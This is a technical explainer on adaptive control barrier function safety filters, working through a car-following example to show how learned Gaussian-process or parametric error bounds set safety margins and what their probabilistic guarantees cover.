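# Control barrier function safety filters that adapt as the system dynamics are learned

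## Background: safe sets, barrier conditions and the model a filter needs

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. The controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration for a car or a set of motor thrusts for a drone. The filter either passes the command on or replaces it with the nearest one that meets a safety condition. The type of controller matters little. It may be an ordinary cruise control or a policy that a reinforcement-learning algorithm is still training by trial and error. Much of the interest in safety filters comes from the second case, because a policy in training will try bad commands, which on real hardware can break the machine or hurt someone.

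Control barrier functions (CBFs) are a common way to build safety filters. A CBF assigns a number to every state of the machine, positive where the machine is safe, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall. To calculate how fast it will fall under a given command, the filter needs the machine's equations of motion. Engineers rarely know these exactly, so they write an approximation in advance, called the nominal model. The difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model is the residual. An adaptive filter estimates the residual from data while the machine runs and reduces its safety margin as the estimate improves.

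### The safe set and the barrier condition

The theory applies to control-affine systems, which have the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), x' is its rate of change, and u is the input, which the filter can alter. The function f describes how the state drifts when the input is zero, and g describes how strongly the input affects each part of the state. Both f and g can be nonlinear in x, but u must enter linearly.

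An engineer specifies safety by choosing a function h, which defines the safe set as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. In this literature, "safe" means that the safe set is forward invariant, so a safety guarantee covers a danger only if h captures it.

Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point of the boundary, that is, when h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there. This condition is awkward to use for designing a controller because it puts no limit on what happens in the interior. The machine may approach the boundary quickly and then need a sudden correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that control laws based on the boundary alone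 are discontinuous and may chatter. Requiring h' ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict, because h could then never fall, and a car could never use any of its spare distance, however much it had.

The barrier condition lies between the two:

h' ≥ −γh, with γ > 0.

Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary, where the condition is the same as Nagumo's.

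This condition keeps a trajectory inside the set because multiplying h' + γh ≥ 0 by e^(γt), which is positive, makes the left side the derivative of e^(γt)h(t). That product therefore never decreases, so h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)h(0), and if h starts at zero or above, it stays there. Outside the set, where h is negative, −γh is positive, so h has to rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) note in *Control Barrier Functions* that a machine pushed out of the set by noise or a modelling error will then move back towards it.

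By the chain rule, h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u, where L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h the gradient multiplied by g. (These are called Lie derivatives.) The function h is a control barrier function if, at every relevant state, some allowed input satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −γh(x).

The general definition replaces γh with α(h), where α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The linear choice remains standard. The 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses it for all its filters. With a general α, the condition is also very unrestrictive. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues states that if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the machine in it, then h satisfies the condition for some α.

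The idea developed over roughly a decade. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used barrier certificates to prove that a given system is safe. Their barrier certificate is a function whose zero level set separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given initial set. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended this to systems with an input, but in effect imposed the strict requirement h' ≥ 0. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, then relaxed the requirement and built it into an optimization problem that a controller can solve as it runs. Their first barriers grew to infinity at the boundary, but the form used above, which is zero there, has since become the usual one.

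### A car that follows another

Car following is a favourite test case in this field, and it is small enough to work by hand. The car in front drives at a constant v0 = 14 m/s. The state of the car behind consists of its speed v and the gap z, and the input is the commanded acceleration a:

v' = a + d

z' = 14 − v

The term d is the residual, whatever the nominal model leaves out: a slope, a headwind, a poor figure for rolling resistance. The nominal model sets it to zero. The safety function is

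h = z − 1.8v.

The factor 1.8 comes from a rule of thumb for drivers, cited by Ames and colleagues (2016), that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. A speed of v metres per second is 3.6v kilometres per hour, and half of that is 1.8v. The front car's speed and the choice of h follow a simulation in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022). In that simulation, the input is the wheel force and the car's mass is uncertain, so the effect of the input is uncertain too. Taking the acceleration as the input avoids that complication for now.

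Suppose v = 20 m/s, z = 40 m, γ = 1 and d = 0. The safety function has the value

h = 40 − 1.8 × 20 = 4,

so the car has 4 metres to spare. The gap changes at z' = 14 − 20 = −6 m/s. The safety function changes at

h' = z' − 1.8v' = −6 − 1.8a.

The barrier condition h' ≥ −γh becomes

−6 − 1.8a ≥ −4.

Adding 6 to both sides gives −1.8a ≥ 2, and dividing by −1.8 reverses the inequality:

a ≤ −1.11 m/s².

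The car must brake, but only gently, and it may still use up some of its 4 metres. The strict requirement h' ≥ 0 would require −3.33 m/s² in the same state. The constant γ sets how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 0.5 the limit is −2.22 m/s², while with γ = 2 the car may accelerate at up to 1.11 m/s² but will have to brake later.

This condition ignores the limits of the brakes. On the boundary, where h = 0, it requires a ≤ (14 − v)/1.8. At 30 m/s that is −8.89 m/s², about nine tenths of the acceleration of gravity. The required braking increases with speed, so with bounded braking z − 1.8v is not a valid CBF at every speed. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues replace it with functions that are positive only where the permitted braking is enough to keep the headway. The 2019 survey gives a more general method, which is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define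 h(x) as the worst value the original requirement would reach if the machine began that manoeuvre at x. The resulting safe set is smaller and often takes a good deal of computation to find.

### The filter as a quadratic program

Let k(x) be the input that the controller proposes. The filter solves

minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −γh(x).

This is a quadratic program (QP): the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear, since at any given moment x is known and L_f h, L_g h and h are just numbers. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the solution needs no solver. Let

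ψ = L_f h + L_g h·k + γh,

the amount by which the proposed input satisfies the condition. If ψ ≥ 0, the filter leaves the input alone. Otherwise it applies

u = k − ψ(L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖²,

which is the shortest move from k to the edge of the permitted region.

In the car, L_g h = −1.8. Suppose the cruise control commands a = 1 m/s². Then ψ = −6 − 1.8 + 4 = −3.8, and the formula gives 1 − (−3.8)(−1.8)/3.24 = −1.11 m/s², which matches the limit found earlier.

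The invariance theorem also requires the filtered input to be a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, meaning roughly that it has no jumps and no infinitely steep stretches. Otherwise, the equations of motion may not have a unique solution. Ames and colleagues proved Lipschitz continuity for a closely related QP without input limits, provided the input affects the barrier, but they did not have a proof once they added limits.

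Computers also act at intervals. A common practice is to solve the QP at each time step and hold the input until the next, although the continuous-time proof does not strictly cover what happens in between. The alternative is to state the condition for discrete steps from the start, as Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, do:

h(x at step t + 1) ≥ (1 − η)h(x at step t), with 0 ≤ η ≤ 1.

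Applying this t times gives h ≥ (1 − η)^t h(0), the discrete counterpart of the exponential bound. With η = 1, the filter requires only that the next state be in the safe set. Smaller values make it intervene earlier, which is why *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats η as a tuning parameter. For short steps of length Δt, the two versions agree if η = γΔt. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 1, η is 0.1, so the car's h may fall from 4 to no less than 3.6 in one step. The nominal model predicts h = 39.4 − 1.8(20 + 0.1a) = 3.4 − 0.18a after that step, so the limit is again a ≤ −1.11 m/s².

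That agreement depends on h being linear in the state. In general the input now appears inside h, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) found in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* that this makes the filter a nonlinear program instead of a QP. If h is not concave, the program is not convex, which Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, describe as an obstacle to computing inputs in real time. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by allowing only linear barriers.

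### When the input does not appear

The car example works because h contains the speed, which the acceleration changes directly. With the more obvious requirement of a fixed minimum gap δ, b = z − δ and b' = 14 − v, which does not contain the acceleration a. L_g b is therefore zero, and the filter cannot change b' through its choice of a. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, start from almost the same example. They define the relative degree of b as the number of times b must be differentiated before the input appears. It is 2 for the fixed gap and 1 for z − 1.8v.

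Their remedy, the high-order CBF, applies the barrier condition repeatedly. With linear functions and two positive constants it reads

ψ₁ = b' + k₁b

ψ₂ = ψ₁' + k₂ψ₁,

and the filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0. For the car, ψ₁ = 14 − v + k₁(z − δ), whose derivative contains v' and hence a. The earlier proof, used twice, does the rest: ψ₂ ≥ 0 keeps ψ₁ from going negative, and ψ₁ ≥ 0 does the same for b. The guarantee covers only trajectories that start with both b ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0, a restriction that *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also notes for its version of the construction. A car that is already at the minimum gap and still closing has b = 0 and b' < 0, so ψ₁ is negative whatever k₁ may be.

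### Shields from temporal logic

Computer scientists have developed a discrete relative of the barrier filter, called a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a finite model of the environment and a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Such requirements can go beyond staying in a set. For example, a valve may have to stay open for three seconds once it opens. Before the machine runs, an algorithm marks the states that violate the requirement, then repeatedly marks states from which the environment can force a violation whatever the machine does, until there are none left to mark. For each remaining state, the shield stores the actions that never lead to a marked state. At run time, it either gives the learner these actions to choose from or overrides any other choice.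 Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee is always relative to the model, so a shield cannot prevent a danger that the model leaves out.

### Estimating the residual with a Gaussian process

Barrier filters depend just as much on their model, but data can supply part of what the model lacks. Suppose the filter commands −1 m/s² for a tenth of a second and the car's speed drops from 20.00 to 19.95 m/s. The actual acceleration was −0.5 m/s², so d was about 0.5 m/s². Cheng and colleagues collect their data this way, subtracting the state predicted by the nominal model from the state the machine reached.

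Gaussian process (GP) regression turns such measurements into predictions for states where there are none. The modeller chooses a kernel k(x, w), which expresses how closely the unknown function's values at x and w should resemble each other; usually it falls off with distance. Given n measurements y with noise variance σₙ², the prediction at a query point q has the mean and variance

μ(q) = cᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

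σ²(q) = k(q, q) − cᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹c.

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured points, c is the column of kernel values between q and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. With no data the mean is zero, so the prediction is the same as the nominal model's.

Suppose d depends only on speed, the kernel is exp(−(v − w)²/8), the noise variance is 0.01, and the car's only measurement is d = 0.5 at 20 m/s. At 20 m/s the GP predicts 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At 22 m/s it predicts 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 30 m/s the measurement has almost no effect, so the GP predicts zero with a standard deviation of 1, as it did before the measurement.

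The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the car has taken measurements, not on how accurate the predictions have been. A badly chosen kernel can therefore produce a small σ around a wrong mean.

### Where the model enters the condition

Castañeda and colleagues point out that the QP needs perfect knowledge of the dynamics because its constraints contain the Lie derivatives L_f h and L_g h, which depend on f and g. If either f or g is wrong, the filter solves the wrong problem without any sign of an error.

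In the car, the true requirement at v = 20 and z = 40 is a ≤ −1.11 − d. Suppose the road slopes downhill at about 5 percent, adding roughly 0.5 m/s², while the filter still uses d = 0. It commands −1.11 m/s², and h falls at 4.9 m/s instead of the permitted 4. If the cruise control's acceleration command stays above the filter's limit, so that the filter remains active, the true behaviour is h' = −h − 0.9. Then h falls from 4 metres to zero in about 1.7 seconds and settles at −0.9. The car follows 0.9 metres closer than the rule allows, although every command met the condition as computed with d = 0. A larger γ reduces the violation, which is 1.8d/γ, but does not remove it. Removing it takes a better estimate of d, or a margin in the condition large enough to cover the remaining error.

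## The barrier condition with a margin for model error

A filter can combine both remedies. It can use the best available estimate of the residual and add a margin for the error that remains. Suppose the true dynamics are

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where f and g are now the nominal model, and the residual d depends on the state but not on the input. (If the effect of the input is uncertain too, the margin depends on u and the filter is no longer a QP.) Suppose also that learning supplies an estimate μ(x) and an error bound e(x), so that for each component i of the state

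|d_i(x) − μ_i(x)| ≤ e_i(x).

With a GP, e is usually a multiplier β times the standard deviation σ(x). The tightened condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + (∂h/∂x)μ(x) − |∂h/∂x|e(x) ≥ −γh(x),

where |∂h/∂x| contains the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The tightened condition is sufficient because it replaces (∂h/∂x)d in the true derivative with a lower bound, (∂h/∂x)μ − |∂h/∂x|e. The model error contributes (∂h/∂x)(d − μ), a sum with one term for each component of the state. Each term is at least −|∂h/∂x_i|e_i, so the sum is at least −|∂h/∂x|e. The true h' is therefore at least as large as the left side of the tightened condition, and any input that meets the tightened condition also meets the true one. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) states this result for a GP model. The argument uses only algebra, so it can fail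 only if the error bound is wrong. A smaller margin would not guarantee the result, because some residual within the bound makes every term reach its lower limit at once.

The new terms do not contain u, so the filter is still a QP with the same closed-form solution. Cheng and colleagues use the discrete-time version and give 2 as the multiplier for 95 percent confidence.

### Conservatism in the car example

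In the car, the residual affects only the speed, and ∂h/∂v = −1.8, so the margin is 1.8e. At v = 20, z = 40 and γ = 1, the condition is −6 − 1.8a − 1.8μ − 1.8e ≥ −4, which gives

a ≤ −1.11 − μ − e.

When μ = 0 and e = 2σ, the limit is −2.11 m/s² for σ = 0.5 and −1.31 m/s² for σ = 0.1. If the road is level, accelerations up to −1.11 m/s² would be safe, so the filter forbids a band of safe accelerations 1 m/s² wide for σ = 0.5 and 0.2 m/s² wide for σ = 0.1. Conservatism is the safe behaviour that a filter forbids because of its margins.

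The margin also lengthens the gap to the car ahead. If the cruise control keeps commanding more speed and the filter stays active, the true behaviour on a level road is h' = −h + 1.8e, so h settles at 1.8e instead of zero. At 14 m/s the rule requires a gap of 25.2 metres, but the car settles 27 metres behind with σ = 0.5 and about 25.6 metres behind with σ = 0.1.

Besides wasting space, a very wide bound can make the condition impossible to meet. With e = 5, the limit is −6.11 m/s². If the brakes can reach only −6 m/s², no command meets the condition, even though gentle braking would be enough on a level road. The filter is then no longer feasible, because feasibility requires at least one allowed input that meets the tightened condition.

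A small σ helps only if the mean is about right. On the 5 percent downhill slope, where d = 0.5, the true limit is −1.61 m/s², so the limit of −1.31 from μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 is unsafe. The GP from the earlier example gives safe limits both before and after its one measurement. Before the measurement, it has mean 0 and σ = 1, which gives a limit of −3.11. Afterward, it has mean 0.50 and σ = 0.10 at 20 m/s, which gives −1.81. The difference from the true limit falls from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s². In general, this difference is e + μ − d, which lies between 0 and 2e as long as the bound holds.

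### A fixed worst-case bound

A robust CBF uses a fixed bound on the model error, which the engineer sets in advance. The bound must be at least as large as the error at any state the machine may visit, and the engineer usually has to guess high.

In their 2025 paper, Gutierrez and Hoagg simulated how a conservative bound on model error affects tracking. A pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a reference that swung to 99 percent of that limit. The initial bound on the unknown acceleration was about 1,005 rad/s². A filter that kept this bound pushed the pendulum off its reference near the limits, while one that updated its bound followed the reference. In a second simulation, of a wheeled robot among obstacles, the filter with the fixed bound intervened constantly and the robot failed to track its target positions. Every filter respected the safety constraints,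 so they differed only in how conservative they were.

A learned bound can also be fixed. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, first train a GP, then apply its largest standard deviation over the operating region at every state. In the car example, the single measurement at 20 m/s would then barely reduce the margin, because σ is still 1 at 30 m/s. But the fixed bound lets them search for a valid barrier before the machine runs, provided the machine has a finite set of inputs.

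### Unknown parameters

An engineer often knows the form of the residual but not its coefficients. The residual is then F(x)θ, where F is a known matrix of functions and θ is a vector of unknown constants. Taylor and Ames (2019) treat car following this way in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, with the same requirement z ≥ 1.8v. Their θ contains three friction coefficients, for the parts of rolling resistance that are constant, proportional to speed, and proportional to speed squared.

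Their method does not need the estimate of θ to converge to the truth. They define

H = h − ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃,

where θ̃ is the error in the estimate and Γ is a matrix that sets how fast the estimate changes. If H starts at zero or above and never falls, h cannot go negative. The rule for updating the estimate cancels the unknown error out of H', so the filter can keep H from falling without knowing θ. For H to start at zero or above, the engineer must know a limit c on the initial error, and the smallest eigenvalue of Γ must be at least c²/(2h) at the starting state.

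The drawback is that the filter must impose the stricter condition h' ≥ 0, calculated with the estimated parameters, instead of h' ≥ −α(h). It cannot compute −α(H) because H contains the true θ, which is unknown, and −α(h) lets h fall too fast because h is larger than H. Taylor and Ames show that for the system x' = θ + u with the safe set −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, trajectories under the looser condition settle into a cycle that repeatedly leaves the set. To make the strict condition less restrictive, they keep h constant away from the boundary, so that the filter acts only near it.

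Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) found in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that this softened version can switch on and off rapidly. They replace the unknown error in H with the largest error possible, given a known convex set that contains θ. The filter can compute the result, so it can let h fall again, but it keeps the machine in a smaller set than the original.

To enlarge that set, Lopez and colleagues discard every parameter value that does not fit the measurements to within a chosen tolerance. They simulated an aircraft in a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second. The ranges for its two unknown parameters shrank by 63.0 and 90.5 percent, and the aircraft reached 97.9 percent of the permitted pitch rate. On a gentler manoeuvre, the ranges shrank by only 16.5 and 77.3 percent because the motion provided less information about the parameters.

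Gutierrez and Hoagg (2024), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation*, prove that with a least-squares estimator the margin goes to zero if the motion stays varied enough to reveal every parameter. They assume noise-free measurements, so a real machine would keep some margin. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, extend the parametric approach to unknown parameters in the effect of the input. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) extends it to barriers of high relative degree, and *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) extends it to discrete-time systems with bounded disturbances.

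The main advantage of parameters is that a measurement at one state gives information about all the others. If d is a constant, a reading at 20 m/s also determines its value at 30 m/s, where the GP learned almost nothing. But the form of F has to be right, because if F has no term for a headwind, no value of θ will account for one.

### An unknown function

A GP needs no such formula, so it suits residuals whose form is unknown. The modeller must instead choose a kernel. The usual guarantees also require some knowledge of the noise and an assumed bound b on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which measures the function's size and roughness according to the kernel. These assumptions are harder to check than a range for a friction coefficient. Gutierrez and Hoagg simply set b to 100 in both of their simulations.

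It would be natural to expect the margin to shrink with every measurement. For a fixed kernel, σ does indeed never rise when a point is added to the data. But the multiplier can. For noise no larger than ρ, the 2025 paper by Gutierrez and Hoagg uses

β = √(b² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + n),

where n is the number of measurements. A new measurement adds 1 to n and increases the subtracted term by the square of its distance from the prediction, in units of the predicted standard deviation (with noise included). So β grows whenever a measurement lands within one standard deviation of the prediction.

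Take the car's GP with b = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and suppose it keeps measuring d = 0.5 at 20 m/s:

| Readings at 20 m/s | β | Error bound at 20 m/s | Error bound at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 25 | 5.07 | 0.10 | 5.07 |

The bound at 20 m/s hardly improves after the first reading, while the bound at 30 m/s grows fivefold, although no reading has shown a larger model error at that speed. The multiplier that Jagtap and colleagues use also includes the number of measurements and a measure of the information in the data.

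Gutierrez and Hoagg keep n fixed at 100 by dropping an old point for each new one. They reserve half of the points for the neighbourhood of the current state and half for the rest of the state space, and drop a point that closely resembles the others. However, σ can rise again where the dropped point lay.

Data can also become outdated. If the road levels out, measurements from the slope describe a residual that no longer exists, yet they still keep σ small. Cheng and colleagues train their GP on only the latest 1,000 or so points to save computation, which also removes old data. Keeping data too long leaves a small margin around an outdated mean, while discarding it too soon makes the margin wide everywhere.

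### Combining successive bounds

In the table, the original bound of 1 at 30 m/s still holds after 25 readings, because the function has not changed. A filter can therefore keep the intersection of all the intervals from μ − e to μ + e that it has computed for a state, so that its limit on the command at that state never becomes stricter as data arrive. Lopez and colleagues intersect their parameter sets in this way, and the 2024 method of Gutierrez and Hoagg keeps the smaller of two valid bounds at each update.

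This is valid only if the residual stays the same and every bound is true. If each bound holds only with some probability, the chance that they all hold is lower than the chance that any given one does.

Suppose the car's sensors measure d to within 0.2 m/s². A reading of 0.5 on the slope puts d between 0.3 and 0.7. The road then steepens until d = 0.8, and a new reading puts it between 0.6 and 1.0. The intersection, 0.6 to 0.7, is narrower than either interval but excludes the true value. At the same speed and gap as before, the filter would allow −1.81 m/s² when the car needs −1.91. If the road had levelled out instead, the new interval would have been −0.2 to 0.2 and the intersection would have been empty, which the filter could have detected.

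Widening the error bound again after a change in the dynamics does not suit every method. The safety proof of Lopez and colleagues requires the bound on the parameter error to keep falling, because a larger bound would shrink the set they protect and could leave the aircraft outside it. With the tightened condition for a state-only residual, the safe set does not change, so a wider bound only makes the filter stricter, as long as some command still meets the condition. To avoid a sudden jump in the command, Gutierrez and Hoagg shift gradually from one GP estimate to the next and average the error bounds with the same weights. The averaged bound is valid whenever both original bounds are.

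### Uncertainty about the safe set

All of these methods take h as given. A robot in an unfamiliar building may know its own dynamics well but not where the obstacles are. Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2022), in *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions*, use the GP to learn h itself from sensor readings such as distances, and set

h(x) = μ(x) − σ²(x).

Khan and colleagues' GP has a prior mean of zero, so h is negative far from any reading, and the filter keeps the robot out until it has data there. Their method requires the dynamics to be known in advance. The margin they subtract is the variance, which is only a tenth of the standard deviation when σ = 0.1, and they attach no probability to it, so it is not an error bound of the kind above. Their proof shows that the robot stays in the learned set while that set is fixed, but not that the learned set lies inside the real free space.

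The sign of the variance term matters. A follow-up paper, *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee, 2025), fits a GP to the surface of an object, with positive values outside the object, but prints h as the mean plus the variance. Taken literally, this formula makes unmeasured space count as safe, though the derivatives in the paper's quadrotor example use a minus sign.

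In *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026) account for the difference between the learned surface and the real one. They choose the kernel's length scale to allow for approximation error and gaps in the sensor's coverage, which guarantees a minimum distance from the true obstacle. Because obstacles can move, they certify the barrier from each scan only for a limited time and blend successive barriers into one that changes smoothly. The guarantee again assumes that the filter stays feasible, and so far they have tested the method in simulations of a unicycle robot.

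## What the probability in a safety guarantee covers

A filter that uses the tightened condition is safe as long as its error bound holds, so the probability in its safety guarantee is really the probability that the bound holds. That probability may refer to one state or to every state at once. The chance involved may also lie in different places: in the residual itself, in the sensor noise, or in the sampling of the data. Filters in this literature use four sorts of bound:

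| Error bound | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Bayesian interval | The residual at one state | The residual is a random draw from the GP's prior |
| Uniform bound | The residual at every state at once | A known limit on the residual's RKHS norm, and noise without heavy tails |
| Deterministic bound | The residual at every state, with certainty | The same limit, and noise that never exceeds a known size |
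| Conformal interval | The next measurement | The next error behaves like the past ones |

### From one state to a whole trajectory

GP regression treats the residual as a random function. Given the data, its value at any one state has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so it lies within 1.96σ of μ with 95 percent probability, which is why Cheng and colleagues use a multiplier of 2. This probability applies to one state, but a filter that acts every 0.1 s relies on 1,000 such intervals in 100 seconds.

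By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 intervals fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. That sum is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the sum down to 0.05, each interval's chance of failing must drop to 0.00005, which requires a margin of 4.06 standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, the car's margin would grow from 0.2 to 0.41 m/s².

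If the 1,000 errors were independent, the 95 percent intervals would all hold with probability 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The true probability is much higher because errors at nearby states are correlated. If a car stays at exactly 20 m/s and collects no new data, it uses the same interval 1,000 times, and the probability remains 95 percent.

For a car that changes speed, the loss lies between these extremes. Suppose the car has taken no measurements, so σ = 1 everywhere, and its speed ranges from 14 to 30 m/s. A formula by Stephen Rice gives the expected number of times that a random function with the car's kernel rises through a level of c standard deviations. This number is e^(−c²/2)/(4π) for each m/s of speed, or 0.17 over the whole range when c = 2. Adding the same number for falls through −2 standard deviations, and the 0.05 chance of starting outside the interval, gives 0.39. The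 interval therefore holds at every speed in the range with a probability of at least 61 percent, however often the filter uses it. Widening the interval to 2.84 standard deviations on each side raises that probability to at least 95 percent.

An interval can fail without causing an accident, because the error may push the car away from danger or h may be large enough to absorb it. But the proof of safety requires the bound to hold at every moment, so it no longer applies once an interval fails.

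The probability attached to a pointwise interval also applies only to a state chosen without regard to the error there, but the residual affects which states the machine reaches. For example, an unmodelled downhill slope makes the car gain speed and may carry it to speeds at which the model is less accurate.

A bound that covers all states at once avoids both problems. Castañeda and colleagues state that their invariance theorem depends on such a bound, which limits all possible deviations together, for every state, input and number of measurements, rather than pointwise. The failure probability δ then applies once to the whole run. Because the bound covers every number of measurements, a filter may also intersect successive intervals without lowering the confidence level, provided the residual does not change.

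### The RKHS norm and the information gain

The usual uniform bound treats the residual as a fixed unknown function, so only the noise is random. The bound then needs a limit on how much the function can vary between measurements, and the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) provides this limit. The RKHS of a kernel k consists of weighted sums of the form Σ aᵢk(·, xᵢ) and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

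In the car example, a residual of 0.5 at both 20 and 21 m/s has a norm of at least 0.52. If the residual instead changes from 0.5 at 20 m/s to −0.5 at 21 m/s, its norm is at least 2.06, even though its magnitude at both speeds is still 0.5. A norm of at most B also keeps the residual's magnitude at or below B at every speed, because the car's kernel has a value of 1 at zero distance. But a small residual can still have a very large norm if it oscillates quickly.

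The multiplier also depends on the information gain, which is the most that N measurements could reveal about the function if someone placed them as informatively as possible. It is the largest value of

½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²)

over all placements. With the car's noise variance of 0.01, one measurement gives 2.3. A hundred measurements at the same speed give only 4.6, because they mostly repeat each other, while a hundred at speeds too far apart to be correlated would give 231. Jagtap and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, but that a greedy choice of points approximates it. For many common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

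### Two multipliers for the same error

Castañeda and colleagues take their multiplier from a 2010 theorem on Gaussian process optimization:

β = √(2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)),

where η is the norm bound and κ the information gain. Suppose N = 100, δ = 0.05 and κ = 10. Then ln(101/0.05) is 7.61, its cube is 441, and the second term is about 1.32 million. The multiplier is at least about 1,150, even if η is zero.

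Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use

β = B + σₙ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ))),

where B is the norm bound, σₙ the noise level, γ the information gain and n the number of state components that the model predicts. With σₙ = 0.1, n = 2 and the same gain and δ, the second term is 0.1 × √(2 × 14.69), so β is about B + 0.54.

The multiplier of Gutierrez and Hoagg from the previous section contains no δ because it allows for the worst noise within the limit ρ. With b = 1 and 100 measurements, it is at most √(1 + 100), or about 10. The guarantee is certain only if the noise never exceeds ρ. Gutierrez and Hoagg describe their noise as normally distributed with standard deviation ρ and never larger than ρ, but about 32 percent of normally distributed errors are larger than one standard deviation. An engineer who wants this certainty has to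 set ρ from the largest error the sensor can make rather than its typical error.

For a norm bound of 1, the multipliers compare as follows:

| Multiplier | Value | Error bound where σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 95 percent | 2 | 0.2 m/s² |
| Capone and colleagues | 1.54 | 0.15 m/s² |
| Gutierrez and Hoagg | up to 10 | up to 1.0 m/s² |
| Castañeda and colleagues | 1,150 | 115 m/s² |

An error bound of 115 m/s² is nearly twelve times the acceleration of gravity, and no car could meet the resulting condition. Reducing it to 0.5 m/s² by repeating readings at one speed would take over 50,000 readings, and the multiplier would grow as readings were added. The actual model error is the same in every row. The difference between 1,150 and 1.54 comes mostly from how tightly the two proofs bound the effect of noise.

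The bound for all states can be smaller than the pointwise one because B = 1 is a strong assumption. It rules out any residual above one prior standard deviation, whereas the Bayesian interval allows for a residual of two or three.

Few people use the large multiplier. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes a constant factor on the standard deviation as a common heuristic. Jagtap and colleagues, whose theorem has the same 300 and the same cubed logarithm, found the norm and the information gain too hard to compute for their jet engine example. They instead fixed the error bound at 0.05, which is 1.4 times their largest standard deviation, and estimated by Monte Carlo simulation that it held with a probability of at least 0.9839. For the same confidence and their 35 samples, the theorem's formula would give a multiplier of more than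 420 even with an information gain of only 1, which is too large for a usable margin. The 0.9839 is a numerical estimate for one simulated engine.

### Where the norm bound comes from

With the better multiplier, most of the margin comes from B. β is 1.54 if B is 1, and 100.54 if B is 100, the value Gutierrez and Hoagg chose. Nobody measures B. An engineer may know that a slope adds at most 0.5 m/s², or how quickly drag changes with speed, but according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to turn such knowledge into a bound on the RKHS norm. The paper studies algorithms that tune a controller by trying only settings that a GP bound marks as safe, and concludes that nobody can ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the norm bound. The argument also applies to barrier filters,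 which use the same bounds.

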